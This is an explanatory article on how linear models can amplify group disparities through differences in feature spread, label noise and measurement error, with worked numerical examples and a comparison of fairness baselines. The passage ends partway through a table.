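# Bias amplification in linear classifiers: how group differences in feature spread and label noise can make a model more unfair than its data

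## What it means for a linear model to be more unfair than its data

Bias amplification is a machine-learning model's tendency to treat groups of people more unequally than its training data would suggest. The best-known measurements come from image recognition, but it also occurs in linear models. A linear model multiplies each of a person's characteristics by a fixed weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Lenders use such scores to predict repayment, and a school might use one to predict grades.

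A hypothetical school predicts final-exam scores from entrance-test scores. Its pupils fall into two equally large groups with the same average score on each exam. Entrance scores have a variance of 100 in group 1 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and 25 in group 2. Each extra point on the entrance test goes with an average of half a point more on the final in group 1 and a full point more in group 2. Random luck on the day of the final adds error with a variance of 20 in group 1 and 21 in group 2. If the school had plenty of data and fitted a separate line to each group, its average squared errors would be 20 and 21, a gap of 1.

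Now the school fits a single line to everybody. The best common slope is the average of the two groups' slopes weighted by their variances, (100 × 0.5 + 25 × 1) / 125 = 0.6. This is close to group 1's slope because widely spread points affect the fitted slope more than bunched ones. Using the common slope instead of a group's own raises that group's error by its variance times the squared difference between the two slopes, which is 100 × 0.1² = 1 for group 1 and 25 × 0.4² = 4 for group 2. The errors become 21 and 25, so the gap between the groups grows from 1 to 4.

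People typically attribute accuracy gaps to under-representation of a group or to spurious correlations between group membership and the outcome (Bell and Sagun, 2022, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*). Under-representation matters because a small group contributes few terms to the average error that training minimizes. A spurious correlation lets a model use some feature, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for the group. Neither explanation applies to the school, which has equal numbers in both groups. Very high and very low entrance scores come more often from group 1, but the group averages are the same, so a linear model cannot use this difference. Keeping group sizes equal and leaving out stand-in features isolates the effect of variability, meaning how widely features spread and how noisy the labels are, though one later case adds features that vary only in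 the minority.

### Linear scores and their errors

For features x and weights w, a linear score is w·x, usually plus a constant. A regression model uses the score as its prediction, while a classifier predicts a positive label (will repay, will pass) when the score exceeds a threshold. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the score and the recorded outcome. It can also produce a classifier if positive labels are coded as +1, negative ones as −1, and the threshold is zero. Logistic regression, a more common choice for classification, also has a linear decision boundary. It converts the score into a probability and chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

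A larger squared error can go with a better decision. For someone whose label is +1, a score of 3 is on the correct side of zero but has a squared error of 4, while a score of −0.1 gives the wrong decision with a squared error of only 1.21. In the school example, if a pass means an above-average final, all of the fitted lines predict a pass for exactly the pupils with above-average entrance scores, so they make the same decisions despite the fourfold gap in squared error. If the pass mark is 10 points above average, the decisions differ, because Group 2's own line predicts a pass from 10 entrance points above average and the common line only from about 17. Much of the exact theory of amplification concerns squared error, so it applies to classifiers only with the caution that a larger squared error need not mean more wrong decisions.

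Most of that theory uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of training examples and λ the strength of the penalty. A large λ shrinks the weights toward zero. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary least squares.

With several features, a matrix takes the place of the school's single variance. The feature covariance Σₛ of group s records how much each feature varies within the group and how the features vary together. If w*ₛ are the correct weights for the group and its features average zero, using w instead adds a squared error of

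(w − w*ₛ)ᵀ Σₛ (w − w*ₛ).

The same error in the weights can therefore cause larger prediction errors for one group than for another. Label noise is random error in the recorded outcome. In regression, it is measured by its variance, σₛ², such as the school's 20 and 21. In classification, it is measured by the probability that a recorded label is flipped.

Finally, test error has parts with different causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias, in this statistical sense, is systematic error: the distance between the best prediction and the typical one, averaged over many possible training samples. Variance is the scatter of predictions around the typical one, because any real model learns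 from one random sample. For squared error the gap between groups is then

|(N₂ − N₁) + (B₂ − B₁) + (V₂ − V₁)|.

In the school example, noise contributes 1 to the gap, systematic error contributes 3, and variance contributes nothing because data are plentiful. These contributions can also have opposite signs and cancel. When error is measured by wrong decisions, variance reduces it where the typical prediction is wrong, because a prediction that varies is sometimes right.

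According to Chen and colleagues, one reason groups differ in the variance part of their error is a difference in feature variance combined with a flexible model. They also prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap in error without further information, unless it adds systematic or random error. Random error generally matters more when the ratio of features to training examples, φ, is high. For models whose size can vary separately from the number of features, ψ is the ratio of fitted parameters to training examples, and a model with ψ above 1 is overparameterized.

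Calling a model "more unfair than its data" requires a baseline, because a dataset contains features and labels but has no error rate until somebody fits a model. Researchers have used several baselines.

### Measuring against the labels

One option is to compare predictions with recorded labels, as *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) did for photographs of people engaged in activities. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions of cooking. For each activity, the metric is the predicted share of the gender over-represented in the training images minus its share in those images. The average increase was 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.072 for activities in which one gender already had a share above 0.7.

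This metric measures who appears among the images with a given label. A lender would more naturally ask how often each group receives a positive prediction. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) uses that simpler form, though it describes it as the same sense of the term. It defines bias amplification as the share of cases predicted positive minus the share that are actually positive. If 60% of applicants would repay and the model predicts repayment for 70%, amplification is 0.10. The definition doesn't involve groups, but one can apply it to each group separately.

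*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) uses an example with small counts to show that the original metric can be badly wrong. Suppose 30 of the 90 people in group 1 have positive labels, as do 20 of the 30 people in group 2. The rate of positive labels is twice as high in group 2, but under the metric group 1 counts as the favored group because it has 30 of the 50 positives. A model that predicts a negative for everyone in group 1 and a positive for everyone in group 2 exaggerates the real pattern as much as possible, yet it scores −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

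Another fault is that the metric measures only the positive correlation. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group have positive labels, and 10 of 50 in the other. Wrongly rejecting the 10 positives in the second group yields an amplification of 0.2, while wrongly accepting the 10 negatives in the first yields only 0.033, although both errors affect 10 people.

The metric also mixes up two kinds of mistake when a model predicts both the activity or object and the person's gender. For example, men's share of images with keyboards rose from 0.70 in the data to 0.83 in the predictions because the gender predictor labeled too many keyboard users as men. The model actually found too few keyboards in images of men, detecting them in 0.20% of those images when the true figure was 0.32%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed only the gender predictor's threshold, so that it labeled the right overall share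 of people as men, average amplification on the object-recognition task fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction had reduced it to 0.021.

Their replacement measures each direction separately. For the effect of group on prediction, it subtracts the rate of positive labels from the rate of positive predictions within each group. The difference keeps its sign if the group is positively correlated with the label and changes sign if not, and the metric averages the results over groups and tasks. In the example with 90 and 30 people, group 1's positive rate falls from 1/3 in the labels to 0 in the predictions, and group 2's rises from 2/3 to 1. Both changes count as +1/3, so the score is 0.33, where the old metric gave −0.6. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), an overview of such metrics, mentions a later variant for several attributes at once that cannot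 distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which applies the directional metric to the automated scoring of English learners' work, expresses the predicted rate minus the true rate as false positives minus false negatives. A model can therefore make many mistakes about one group and still show no amplification when measured by comparing rates, if the two kinds of mistake balance.

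The labels may also be the wrong standard for judging a model. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, yet the false-positive rates of two racial groups differed widely at all realistic thresholds. The training labels in such settings typically come from arrest records, so matching them can mean reproducing past bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that logistic regression trained on COMPAS data made predictions that were more biased than the dataset, measuring bias by the rate of favorable outcomes for Black defendants divided by the rate for everyone else. It infers that COMPAS itself probably amplifies bias by at least as much. Wang and Russakovsky's direct measurement gives that inference little support, though they used differences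 in rates rather than a ratio.

### One model or two

A second baseline replaces the labels with another pair of models. Train one model on each group alone, measure the difference in their test errors, and see whether a model trained on everybody has a larger difference. Bell and Sagun introduced this comparison for image classifiers, using accuracy and groups of equal size. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, adapted it to regression. Write f₁ and f₂ for the separate models, f for the pooled model and Rₛ for the test error on group s. Then

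EDD = |E R₂(f₂) − E R₁(f₁)|

ODD = |E R₂(f) − E R₁(f)|

ADD = ODD / EDD.

EDD, the expected (or estimated) difficulty disparity, is the separate-model gap. ODD, the observed difficulty disparity, is the pooled gap. The amplification ratio, ADD, is ODD divided by EDD. The pooled model amplifies the gap when ADD is above 1 and deamplifies it when ADD is below 1. E denotes an average over random training samples and any other randomness in training. Averaging matters because fairness measures often vary between training runs even when accuracy hardly changes. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave no error bars for such a measure.

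The school has an EDD of 1, an ODD of 4 and an ADD of 4 if one measures error against recorded exam results. Subramonian and colleagues measure it against the true function instead:

Rₛ(f) = E[(f(x) − f*ₛ(x))² | s],

where f*ₛ(x) is the correct prediction before any label noise. Noise in the test labels then drops out, and noise matters only through the damage it does to training. By this definition the school's separate models have errors of 0 and 0, its pooled model has errors of 1 and 4, and the ratio would require dividing 3 by zero. Small denominators are a real weakness of the ratio, and so is its silence about which group does worse.

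The argument for this baseline is that separate models show how unequal the results would be from each group's data alone, so any further inequality comes from combining the groups. The baseline also matches a decision that practitioners face. But the separate gap depends on the type of model as well as the data. Bell and Sagun stress that what is difficult for one type of model may be easy for another, so changing the type can change the baseline as well as the result. Pooling two groups of equal size also gives the combined model twice as many training examples as each separate model. This reduces random error, while the compromise between groups may add systematic error, and the ratio combines both effects.

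In US consumer credit, unlike in the school example, the pooled model adds little to the disparity. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit records for 50 million people to mortgage and demographic data. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, by a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters above non-defaulters in risk. Training separate models for each group, whether logistic or more flexible, hardly reduced the difference. About half of it came from the contents of the credit files, such as short histories and few loans. The amplification ratio here is therefore near 1, but that doesn't make the score fair. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups would cut differences in approval rates by about half.

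### A gap of zero

The most demanding baseline is a model given everything that determines the outcome. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, imagine students whose knowledge of several subjects, z, fully determines an entrance-exam score through a linear formula, y = β·z + α. A model given z could predict y perfectly for everyone, so both groups would have zero error and there would be no gap between them. But the model has only x = z + u, where u is measurement error, for instance in earlier exam results. Khani and Liang call the absolute difference in the groups' average losses the statistical loss discrepancy, and in their setting all of it is due to measurement error.

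They apply the same amount of error to everybody and assume unlimited data, so neither poorer records for one group nor a shortage of examples can be responsible. But their baseline is idealized. No school observes knowledge directly, and if chance affects real outcomes differently across groups, even perfect measurement leaves a gap in errors. The baseline helps explain where inequality in errors comes from, but because it also counts disparity that would remain if each group had its own model, it shows little about whether pooling the groups made that inequality worse.

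### One classifier under all three baselines

The same model can be more unfair than its data by one baseline but not by another. The table gives invented figures for a classifier and two groups of equal size. The pooled model's false positives and false negatives each make up 5% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share with a positive true label) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
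| Predicted positive rate, pooled model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Test error, pooled model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Test error, separate models | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Test error, perfectly measured features | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Compared with the labels, the model shows no amplification, since its predicted rates equal the true ones. Compared with separate models, the ratio is 10/15, or 0.67, which is deamplification, but it arises because group 1 does worse under the pooled model while group 2 does no better. Compared with perfect measurement, the whole 10-point gap is excess. All three conclusions are correct, so anyone who reports only one has determined the answer by choosing the baseline.

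Studies of variability also use different baselines. Leino and colleagues compare a classifier's predictions with its labels when many features are only weakly informative. Khani and Liang study regression and start from a gap of zero. Bell and Sagun use separate models as the baseline for image classifiers. Subramonian and colleagues use the same baseline in their regression theory, where they vary feature covariance, label noise and model size. Predicting amplification on a real dataset with that theory also requires the separate-model gap, because it is the denominator of the ratio.

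Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, study a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1 and measure bias differently, as one group's accuracy divided by the other's. They treat a ratio below 0.8 as high bias, by analogy with the 80% rule for disparate impact. This ratio has no baseline in the data, but they also compare it with the ratio from classifiers trained on each group alone. For the model in the table, group 2's accuracy divided by group 1's is 0.89 with pooled training and 0.84 with separate training, so here too pooling brings the groups' accuracies closer together.

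## Equal base rates, but features that are less informative for one group

A lender can approve two groups at different rates even though they repay loans at the same rate, if its records predict repayment better for one group. This is bias amplification because the approval rates differ more than the repayment labels do. Leino and colleagues calculated how much even the most accurate classifier over-predicts the more common label when its features are uninformative. They also found that training on too little data causes further over-prediction, which better training can remove.

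### How the best classifier over-predicts the common label

Suppose the features follow a normal distribution within each class, with average μ₁ for people with positive labels and μ₀ for people with negative ones, and the same covariance Σ in both classes. Leino and colleagues also assume that features are independent within a class, though the algebra needs only the shared covariance. How well the features separate the classes then depends on a single number, the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages:

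D = √[(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)].

For one feature, D is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. Doubling the spread halves D.

Let p be the base rate and ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a person with features x has a positive label are

ℓ + wᵀ(x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2), where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The classifier with the fewest mistakes is linear: it predicts a positive whenever this sum is above zero. The term ℓ is the same for everybody, and the other term is the evidence from a person's own features. Among people with positive labels the evidence averages D²/2, among people with negative labels it averages −D²/2, and in both classes its standard deviation is D. The chance of a positive prediction is therefore Φ(ℓ/D + D/2) for a true positive and Φ(ℓ/D − D/2) for a true negative, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard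 normal variable falls below z. Weighting the two chances by the size of each class and subtracting the base rate gives the over-prediction:

B = p Φ(ℓ/D + D/2) + (1 − p) Φ(ℓ/D − D/2) − p.

This is Leino and colleagues' Proposition 1 with its terms rearranged. Nothing enters it except p and D.

When D is small, the evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh the base rate. With p = 0.6, ℓ is about 0.41, so a negative prediction requires evidence below −0.41. If D is 2, the evidence for a typical true negative is −2, and the classifier predicts a negative. If D is 0.5, the evidence is only −0.125, so the classifier predicts a positive. As D approaches zero, the classifier gives everyone the majority label. Over-prediction grows quickly as the classes become more imbalanced. With a base rate of 0.75 and a D of 0.5, the formula gives a predicted positive rate of 99%. When the base rate is exactly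 one half, ℓ is zero and there is no over-prediction at any D.

Leino and colleagues compared the formula with four public datasets, using Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that fits a normal distribution to each feature within each class. The table lists their measurements next to the values the formula gives for each dataset's D and base rate.

| Dataset | D | Base rate | Over-prediction, formula | Over-prediction, measured |
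|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Breast cancer | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Drug consumption | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The agreement is rough, but the two datasets with the least separation and the most unequal classes have the largest skew. The datasets are favorable cases, because Leino and colleagues chose ones that roughly fit the formula's assumptions and on which naive Bayes beat logistic regression. Even so, the breast-cancer classifier was 94% accurate, while those assumptions imply about 83%.

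### Two groups with the same base rate

Leino and colleagues' formula can be applied to each group separately, though they did not compare groups themselves. Suppose 60% of applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. In both groups, repayers average 55 points on the lender's score and defaulters average 45. The standard deviation within each class is 5 points in group 1 and 20 in group 2, so D is 2 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. The lender uses the most accurate cutoff for each group.

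| | Group 1 (D = 2) | Group 2 (D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 60% |
| Best cutoff (points) | 49.0 | 33.8 |
| Repayers approved | 88.5% | 85.6% |
| Defaulters approved | 21.3% | 71.3% |
| Predicted positive rate | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Wrong decisions | 15.4% | 37.2% |

The predictions have a gap of about 18 points between the groups, although the labels have none. The errors confirm this, because over-prediction equals wrong approvals minus wrong rejections. In group 2, the model wrongly approves 28.5% of applicants and wrongly rejects 8.7%, a difference of 19.8 points. In group 1, the figures are 8.5% and 6.9%, a difference of 1.6 points.

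Nearly all of the gap comes from defaulters. Group 2's cutoff is 11 points below the average score of its own defaulters, so most of them pass. Whether this benefits the group depends on how a loan that ends in default affects the borrower. The direction of the gap also depends on the base rate. If only 40% of each group would repay, the results are mirrored, with approval rates of 38% in group 1 and 20% in group 2, and the lender rejects most of group 2's repayers. At a base rate of 50%, the lender approves half of each group, but 16% of its decisions are wrong in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

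### The step from probabilities to decisions

In this example, the average estimated probability of repayment is 60% in both groups. The 18-point gap appears only when the lender turns probabilities into decisions, because it approves applicants with a 55% chance of repaying and applicants with a 95% chance alike.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved a more general version that does not assume normal distributions. Their result covers any calibrated classifier, meaning one whose probabilities are right on average. For example, 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of having a label do have it. Choosing the most likely label for each person over-predicts the most common label as much as possible when the features are useless, and not at all when they are perfect. In between, the over-prediction is at most the average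 probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels. Dong and colleagues contrast this over-prediction with the amplification that Leino and colleagues observed, arguing that the over-prediction occurs even in calibrated classifiers. The contrast holds only for the amplification that comes from too little training data, because the classifier in Proposition 1 is also calibrated.

The evidence comes from a commercial file of US voters in which each person's race is predicted, mainly by choosing the most likely category. The classes here are demographic groups. In North Carolina, where voters report their own race, the file undercounted African Americans by 28.2%. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and choosing the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9. White voters are not the largest group in Hawaii or Washington, DC, and there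 the same rule overcounted Asian voters in Hawaii and Black voters in DC, as expected if it favors the most common label.

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, found the same pattern among Florida voters. Assigning each voter the most likely racial category, using a standard model based on surnames and addresses, overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead gave errors of −1.4 and −0.8 points. Averaging works for estimating group shares, but not for a lender, who has to approve or reject each applicant.

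Leino and colleagues call this part of bias amplification unavoidable, because any change to the best classifier makes it less accurate. The loss of accuracy can be small. Raising group 2's cutoff from 33.8 to 45.8 points lowers its approval rate to 60% and increases its share of wrong decisions only from 37.2% to 38.7%. Dong and colleagues also found a small loss with real data. They chose labels for the whole North Carolina file together, so that the totals matched the model's average probabilities, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 84.1%. Drawing each person's label at random according to the probabilities also matched the totals, but accuracy was only 77.6%.

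Accuracy is also an odd goal for a lender, because it weights wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. If a wrong approval costs 1.5 times as much as a wrong rejection, the best cutoff is 50 points for both groups, and the approval rates become 57% in group 1 and 52% in group 2. The 18-point gap in group 2's favor therefore comes as much from the assumed costs as from the data.

Better information reduces both the gap in approvals and the gap in errors. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables when the available ones predict the outcome less well for one group, and suggest clustering similar people to find where the errors differ most. Closing the gap may require many extra measurements. For features that are independent within each class, D² values add up, so group 2 would need 16 scores as good as its present one to reach group 1's D of 2.

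### Weak features that get too much weight

When the classes are equally common, the best classifier has no skew, so any skew in a trained one must come from training. Leino and colleagues studied this case using logistic regression trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch. Their data had two strong features, one higher on average in class 1 and the other in class 0, and many weak features, all higher on average in class 1. Every feature's average differs by 1 between the classes, but the strong features have a variance of 1 and the weak ones a larger variance. The best weight for a feature is the difference in averages divided by the variance, so a weak feature with variance 10 should get a tenth of the weight of a strong one.

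With too few examples, training gave the weak features too much weight. One inflated weight does little harm, but here hundreds of them favored the same class. Leino and colleagues give the example of guessing gender from photographs of faces. If long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiles and necklaces are each slightly more common among women, and only neckties and mustaches point clearly to men, a model that gives the weak features too much weight will label too many people as women, even if it was trained on equal numbers of women and men.

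They averaged results over 100 training runs and varied the conditions:

- **Sample size.** The skew was largest with 100 examples and diminished with 500 and 1,000, as the weights approached their best values.
- **Number of weak features.** With the variance fixed at 10, the skew toward class 1 increased as they added up to about 400 weak features.
- **Variance of the weak features.** With 256 weak features, little skew appeared until the variance was high enough, and larger samples raised the variance required. At very high variance, training eventually reduced the features' weights and the skew declined.
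- **Training method.** Stochastic gradient descent produced almost the same skew when it minimized other loss functions, including that of the support vector machine, another linear classifier. Logistic regression trained with L-BFGS, which uses all the data at every step, had a weaker skew and in fewer settings. A support vector machine trained with its usual specialized solver had little.

Inflated weights also occur without stochastic gradient descent. Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues showed by simulation in *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size* (2009) that small samples push logistic regression's weights away from zero. In an example from *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018), where the number of features is not small relative to the number of examples, theory predicts fitted weights about 1.5 times the true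 ones. But multiplying every weight and the constant by 1.5 changes no decision, because each score stays on the same side of zero. A skew arises only if the weak features' weights are out of proportion to the rest of the model.

The constant deserves more attention than the number of weak features. In the synthetic data a weak feature averages 0.5 over both classes, so any positive weight on it raises everyone's score, and the constant has to fall to compensate. If it falls too slowly, the model predicts class 1 too often. Centering the features, by subtracting each one's average before training, makes the two classes mirror images. A training method that starts from zero and treats the classes alike then favors neither on average, however many weak features there are. This symmetry implies that centering would remove the skew from this design without deleting any features.

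One of their synthetic datasets fits this account. It had 100 examples, two strong features and 1,000 weak ones with a variance of 3. The trained model over-predicted class 1 by 24.1 points and was 74.9% accurate, so it misclassified about half of class 0 and only about 1% of class 1. The weak features are also very useful in combination. The best classifier using all 1,002 features would make almost no mistakes, while the best one using only the two strong features would be 76% accurate.

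Stopping training early can leave a skew between groups as well as between classes. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent on a dataset with a small minority can first settle near a model fitted to the majority alone, then need much longer to account for the minority. In an image dataset with a minority of about 3%, this last stage took an average of 469 passes through the data, though it changed the network's weights by only 0.6% of their overall size. Their groups differ greatly in size, so the result does not explain gaps between groups of equal size.

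### Removing features

Leino and colleagues tested two remedies that delete features according to their influence, the average effect of a small change in a feature on the model's score. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight. *Feature parity* deletes features that point to the majority class until each class has the same number, using influence to avoid deleting the useful ones. The *experts* method keeps only the features with the most positive and most negative influence. It chooses how many of each to keep so that the skew is as small as possible without increasing the error on the training data. In a deep network, both methods apply to the final layer, which is a linear model of features that the earlier layers compute.

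The table gives their results. The experiments on CIFAR10 (telling birds from frogs) and CelebA (predicting whether people had labeled a face attractive) used deep networks, and the others used logistic regression.

| Dataset | Skew before | Skew, parity | Skew, experts | Accuracy before | Accuracy, parity | Accuracy, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 47.3% | 47.2% | 10.0% | 52.7% | 52.8% | 90.2% |
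| Smokers | 47.4% | 45.4% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| Synthetic | 24.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| Colon | 23.1% | 22.9% | 22.6% | 58.5% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Glioma | 17.4% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| CelebA | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Arcene | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
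| PC/Mac | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Micromass | 0.68% | 0.66% | 0.69% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The experts method removed about 97% of the skew on CelebA and roughly 80% on the prostate, smokers and CIFAR10 data, though accuracy on the smokers data rose only to 59%. Feature parity did best on arcene, where it removed more than three quarters of a small skew. Another version of the paper gives the remaining skew for prostate as 9.8%, which is more plausible because a skew can't exceed the error rate, which was 9.8%. The paper's text gives the original accuracy as 57.7%, but both versions of the table give 52.7%.

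The remedies achieved little on some datasets. They hardly changed the results on colon and micromass, and on PC/Mac the experts method reduced skew by a fifth of a percentage point while lowering accuracy by a full point. On the synthetic data, which was built to show the problem, it removed almost none of the skew. The comparison method, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero, cut the skew on the synthetic data to 5.7% but also lowered accuracy to 71.4%. On the colon data, it increased the skew to 35.5% and raised accuracy to 64.5%. That accuracy equals the majority class's share of the data, so the classifier was evidently giving every example the majority label.

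The prostate result also fits poorly with the explanation that motivated the remedies. Only 44.4% of the features in that dataset point to the majority class, yet the model over-predicted that class by 47 points. Equalizing the number of features on each side had almost no effect, but deleting most of the weak features helped a great deal. With 5,966 features and only 102 examples, the model probably overfit, meaning that noise in the training sample determined many of its weights. The experts method is a reasonable remedy for overfitting, whichever class the features favor.

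### From classes to groups

Leino and colleagues' metric ignores group membership, as Wang and Russakovsky note, so we can infer little about a gap between groups from a skew between classes. If a model over-predicts repayment by 10 points in both groups, the difference between their approval rates is the same as the difference between their repayment rates in the labels. The skew widens the gap only if it differs between groups, for instance because the weak features vary more in one of them. Leino and colleagues' experiments did not test this.

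The two-group calculation produces a gap when each group has its own cutoff, but a lender that applies one cutoff to everyone gets a different gap. For two equally large groups with the scores described above, the most accurate single cutoff is about 48.6 points. This is close to group 1's own cutoff because moving it would add many mistakes in group 1 and prevent few in group 2. With this cutoff, the lender approves 63% of group 1 and 55% of group 2. For the same data and the same aim of accuracy, the approval rate in group 2, which has the noisier scores, is 18 percentage points higher than in group 1 under separate cutoffs and 9 percentage points lower under a common one.

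## The same measurement error applied to groups with different spread

In the 1970s, economists studied what an employer should do with a test that measures one group's skill less reliably than another's. Their theory of statistical discrimination concerns employers who dislike no group but cannot observe skill directly. Phelps put the theory in mathematical form in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), and Aigner and Cain simplified and criticized it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). The same mathematics explains how equal measurement error produces a gap between groups in Khani and Liang's regression setting.

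### Discounting a noisy score

Suppose an applicant's test score y is true skill q plus random error u. Skill averages a in the applicant's group, and skill and error are independent and follow normal distributions. The best estimate of skill is then

E(q | y) = (1 − γ)a + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The reliability γ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. When γ is 1, the employer can use scores without adjustment. When γ is 0, scores are useless and the best estimate for everyone is the group average. For values between 0 and 1, the employer shrinks each score toward the group average.

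For example, suppose skill averages 50 points with a variance of 100 in each of two groups, and the error variance is 25 in group 1 and 100 in group 2. Reliability is then 0.8 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. For a score of 70, the employer's estimate is 66 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. For a score of 30, the estimates are 34 and 40. The noisier test hurts group 2's high scorers and helps its low scorers.

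Aigner and Cain thought lower reliability for Black workers was the realistic case, citing a 1973 review in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. Phelps concentrated instead on the case where the test error is the same for everyone but employers believe that skill varies more among Black applicants. The same amount of error matters less when skill varies more, so γ is higher for Black applicants, and at high enough scores the employer rates a Black applicant above a white applicant with the same score.

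Shrinkage doesn't change a group's average. If employers pay people their estimated skill, two groups with equal average skill receive equal average pay, which is why Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps's model described economic discrimination. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, notes that this holds for any distribution of skill, as long as pay is a linear function of the estimate. A hiring cutoff is not linear. If the employer in the example hires everyone with an estimate of at least 60, it hires 13% of group 1 and 8% of group 2, because group 2's estimates are bunched more tightly around 50. With a cutoff of 40, it hires 87% of group 1 and 92% of group 2.

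### Equal error for everyone

Khani and Liang's students have the same linear relationship between knowledge and exam results in both groups, y = β·z + α, and the same distribution of measurement error u. The model uses least squares on x = z + u and doesn't know who belongs to which group. With one feature, the fitted slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The error is unrelated to y, so it leaves the covariance at β Var(z), but it adds Var(u) to the variance of x:

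β̂ = β Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)).

The multiplier has the same form as γ, but here it depends on the variance of the whole population. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), the slope falls by half if the error's standard deviation equals the feature's, and by about 10% if it is a third as large. More data does not help, and neither do more accurate labels, because random errors in labels average out. The problem also occurs in nonlinear models. Ting trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy examples of y = 2x, and its predictions flattened as much as linear regression's. Penalizing large weights made no difference at any strength Ting tried.

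With several features, let Λ = (Σz + Σu)⁻¹Σu, where Σz and Σu are the covariances of the true features and the errors. The fitted weights are β̂ = β − Λβ. The constant adjusts so that the average prediction for the whole population is right, and the error for a person with true features z is

y − ŷ = (Λβ)ᵀ(z − μ) − β̂ᵀu,

where μ is the population average. The second term has the same distribution in both groups. The first grows with a person's distance from the population average, and with one feature it means that the model underestimates people with high outcomes and overestimates people with low ones. A group can be affected more because its own average is far from μ or because its members are widely spread.

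Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 follows from averaging this error, and its square, within each group. Let Δμ and ΔΣ be group 2's average and covariance minus group 1's, and let p₁ and p₂ be the groups' shares of the population. Then

gap in average error = |(Λβ)ᵀΔμ|

gap in squared error = |(Λβ)ᵀΔΣ(Λβ) − (p₂ − p₁)((Λβ)ᵀΔμ)²|.

The gap in average error depends on the difference in means. With one feature, the model underestimates outcomes for the group with the higher average. The gap in squared error has one term for the difference in variances and another for the difference in group sizes. The size term matters only if the means differ, since the population average is then closer to the larger group's average. Group sizes also have an indirect effect, even when the means are equal. Λ depends on the variance of the whole population, so the larger group has more influence on how much the slope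 flattens.

### A gap that pooling can shrink or widen

Suppose one feature has the same mean in both groups, a true variance of 1 in group 1 and 4 in group 2, and an error variance of 1 in both. The target equals the true feature. If the groups are equally large, the population variance is 2.5 and the fitted slope is 2.5/3.5, or 0.714. A group's squared error is (1 − 0.714)² times its true variance, plus 0.714² times the error variance. The table gives the results for this mix of groups and two others.

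| | Slope | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Gap | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 | |
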